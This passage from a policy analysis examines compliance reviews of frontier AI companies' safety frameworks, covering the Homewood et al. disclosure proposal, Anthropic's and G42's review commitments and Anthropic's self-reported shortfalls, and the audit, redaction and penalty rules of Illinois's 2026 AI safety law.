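Homewood and colleagues also suggest that publishing results could reduce the pressure to release untested models. A company has a reason to cut corners if it fears its rivals are doing so, and a credible review could show that they aren't. Homewood and colleagues consider this evidence particularly valuable because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

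Anthropic's current framework works in a similar way. The company says it cannot commit alone to its strictest safety recommendations, but some of its commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following those recommendations. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. Published reviews could supply some of that information.

Disclosure would make AI companies only partly answerable to governments and the public, because a compliance review measures each company against its own promises. If one of Anthropic's rivals follows a weak framework perfectly, a clean result gives Anthropic no reason to think the rival is safe. A bad result could even make the race between companies worse. A company that learns its main competitor skipped its safety tests might conclude that it has to skip its own to keep up.

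### Governments as readers

According to the proposal, giving governments a detailed report would have two advantages. Officials would understand more about what AI companies are doing, which would build the state's capacity to deal with them. Officials could also vouch for a review to people who had seen less of it. The proposal argues that existing partnerships and secure government systems would reduce the risk of leaks.

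The Frontier AI Compliance Review Proposal compares compliance reviews to bank examinations. In the United States, examiners give each bank a confidential rating for soundness. Depositors never see the rating, but they have some protection because the supervisor can order a badly run bank to change its practices. The supervisor also has its own access to the bank's records, so it does not depend on what the bank chooses to share.

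A government body that receives a voluntary AI review may have neither power. Anthropic, for example, works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on independent testing. A report showing that a company had ignored its own framework would inform either body, but would not by itself let that body order a change. The body might also hesitate to criticise the company in public if it relied on the company's goodwill for access. The bank comparison therefore supports confidential reports to officials who can act on them, but gives much less support when the officials lack that power.

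An official's endorsement is informative only if the official would sometimes refuse to give it and has seen enough to know when. An official who reads the reviewer's conclusions but none of the evidence can confirm little more than that a review took place.

Giving the recipient more power could also weaken the review. Homewood and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure to bodies close to regulators might lead companies to censor themselves. A company that expects its report to reach an enforcement agency could narrow the scope of the review or offer the reviewer organisation charts instead of interviews. The report might then look better than one written for the board alone, because the reviewer had seen less. Homewood and colleagues don't resolve this problem. Bank supervisors reduce it by making access compulsory, which a voluntary review cannot do.

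### Publishing a failure without stopping a release

Homewood and colleagues treat disclosure and delay as separate choices. After a bad review, a company could carry on as normal, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. These actions might include training a model, using it internally or releasing it to the public.

The minimalist approach involves no delays. The more ambitious approach ties some delays to a few key areas, and the comprehensive approach ties them to a broader set. None of the three requires a company to wait until it complies with its whole framework. The company could also choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with before deciding whether a delay applies.

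Because companies may mix approaches, a company could report in a published summary that it had not complied with its framework, do nothing about the failure, and release a new model the next day while remaining within the proposal. Another company could postpone a release for months without telling anyone why.

A promise to delay is easier to enforce if outsiders can see the result that is supposed to trigger it. Suppose a company promises to hold back its next model if a reviewer finds its safety testing noncompliant. Unless the finding is published, only insiders can check whether the company released the model anyway. The proposal adds that a company in a hurry to end a delay may make an inadequate fix, so outsiders would also need to know whether the reviewer had checked the fix.

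### What companies have published so far

Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already promised outside compliance reviews when the proposal came out in May 2025, but neither appears to have published any results.

Anthropic has promised an annual review that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the clause does not commit it to publishing the result. No completed compliance review appears in Anthropic's log of changes to the framework, which runs to May 2026, or on its Transparency Hub, a public account of its voluntary commitments updated on 23 July. The hub does list outside model evaluations and a certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, but neither checks whether Anthropic followed its own framework.

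Anthropic may have commissioned a review and kept it private, which its clause allows. If so, the public has received less than it would have under the minimalist package, in which a company at least announces that a review took place.

G42 promised in a press release to "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". On its website, G42 also promises annual transparency reports, but its summary of the framework does not include any review results.

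The most detailed public account of noncompliance comes from Anthropic. In October 2024, after the framework's first year, the company listed four shortfalls in its own compliance. One was the late evaluations mentioned earlier. Anthropic had also changed a test of how well its models work autonomously without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

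The missing techniques look more serious than a three-day delay, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but readers have only the company's word for it and can't tell whether there were other shortfalls.

Anthropic responded to one shortfall by starting to track the gaps in its testing techniques, but for the other three it changed the policy. For instance, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A company can become compliant by changing its behaviour or its promises, and it would pass a later review either way. Readers can tell which it changed only if they can compare the old and new versions of its policy, as they can with Anthropic's.

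The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, but advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create some way of auditing its framework. It found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

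Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety of frontier AI, after California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that its annual audit goes significantly further than the other two states' laws. California has no audit requirement. Accounts of New York's law conflict. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the audit as absent from both earlier laws, but Capitol News Illinois reported that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it. New York does not require an annual audit on either account.

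The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected.

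From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Annual audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

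The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in a compliance review, and whether it met the Act's other duties on frameworks and transparency. Those duties include publishing a report with each new model and not making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the auditor does not review whether the framework is adequate. A company must describe how it sets danger thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the Act does not say how strict either must be. Since breaking a promise can now lead to a fine, a cautious company has a reason to promise less. It would still have to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

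The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the company publishes under the Act. That would be a real improvement on current third-party AI assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that even the best of these do not draw extensively on non-public information, unlike audits in established industries. The company can still make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. It also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result.

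### What Illinois and the public will see

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and cover the company's internal controls. It must also describe the audit method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell an audit based on interviews and logs from one based on organisation charts.

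Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report. The company may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it may not redact findings just because they are embarrassing. It must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

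The company sends the redacted report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Either can ask for access to the report, but the Illinois General Assembly let the company keep its redactions even then. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the agencies' possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the agencies might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. The audit provisions don't require the company to hand one over. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so it should at least still exist if a court later asks for it.

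Compared with the comprehensive package, Illinois gives the public more but may give the government less.

| Reader | Comprehensive package | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary report | Summary and redacted full report |
| Government | A more complete private version with detailed results | The same redacted report as the public |
| Enterprise customers | The same private version as the government | The same redacted report as the public |

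Homewood and colleagues don't specify how complete the private version would be. A company could fill it with details or make it only slightly longer than the summary.

The Illinois arrangement makes it hard for officials to vouch for an audit. If they have read only the public version, they cannot reassure the public about the redacted passages. Other parts of the Act do give them some private information. Large developers must send the state agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. These reports could build the state's capacity in the way the authors hoped, but officials learn little from them about whether an auditor missed something.

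In the invented example, an Illinois auditor would have to decide whether ten months without a threat-model review was a "material" deviation. If so, the public could read about it in the report, along with the company's explanation. If not, the auditor could find that the company had substantially complied, and the missed reviews might appear only in the section on internal controls. The Act does not define "material", so the first few audits may strongly influence how the word is interpreted.

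### What Illinois can do with a bad audit

The attorney general can sue a company for failing to have the audit done, publish a required document or follow its own framework, or for making a prohibited false statement. The attorney general could therefore use a published report of a material deviation as evidence in a lawsuit, a power that readers of a voluntary review lack. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, so their only recourse is publicity if the attorney general decides not to sue.

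The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the audit requirement covers. It would be trivial for the largest developers, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more to them.

The Act also doesn't let the state block a release because a company failed its audit. It bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. As in the voluntary proposal, a company could publish a bad result and release its next model on schedule, though in Illinois it would risk a fine for the underlying breach.

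These penalties give companies a reason to be guarded with auditors, as Homewood and colleagues feared. The Illinois General Assembly partly addressed this by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation to the attorney general or the state agency if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on what it has done. An employee who thinks the auditor was misled can therefore go directly to the state and describe what the redacted report leaves out.
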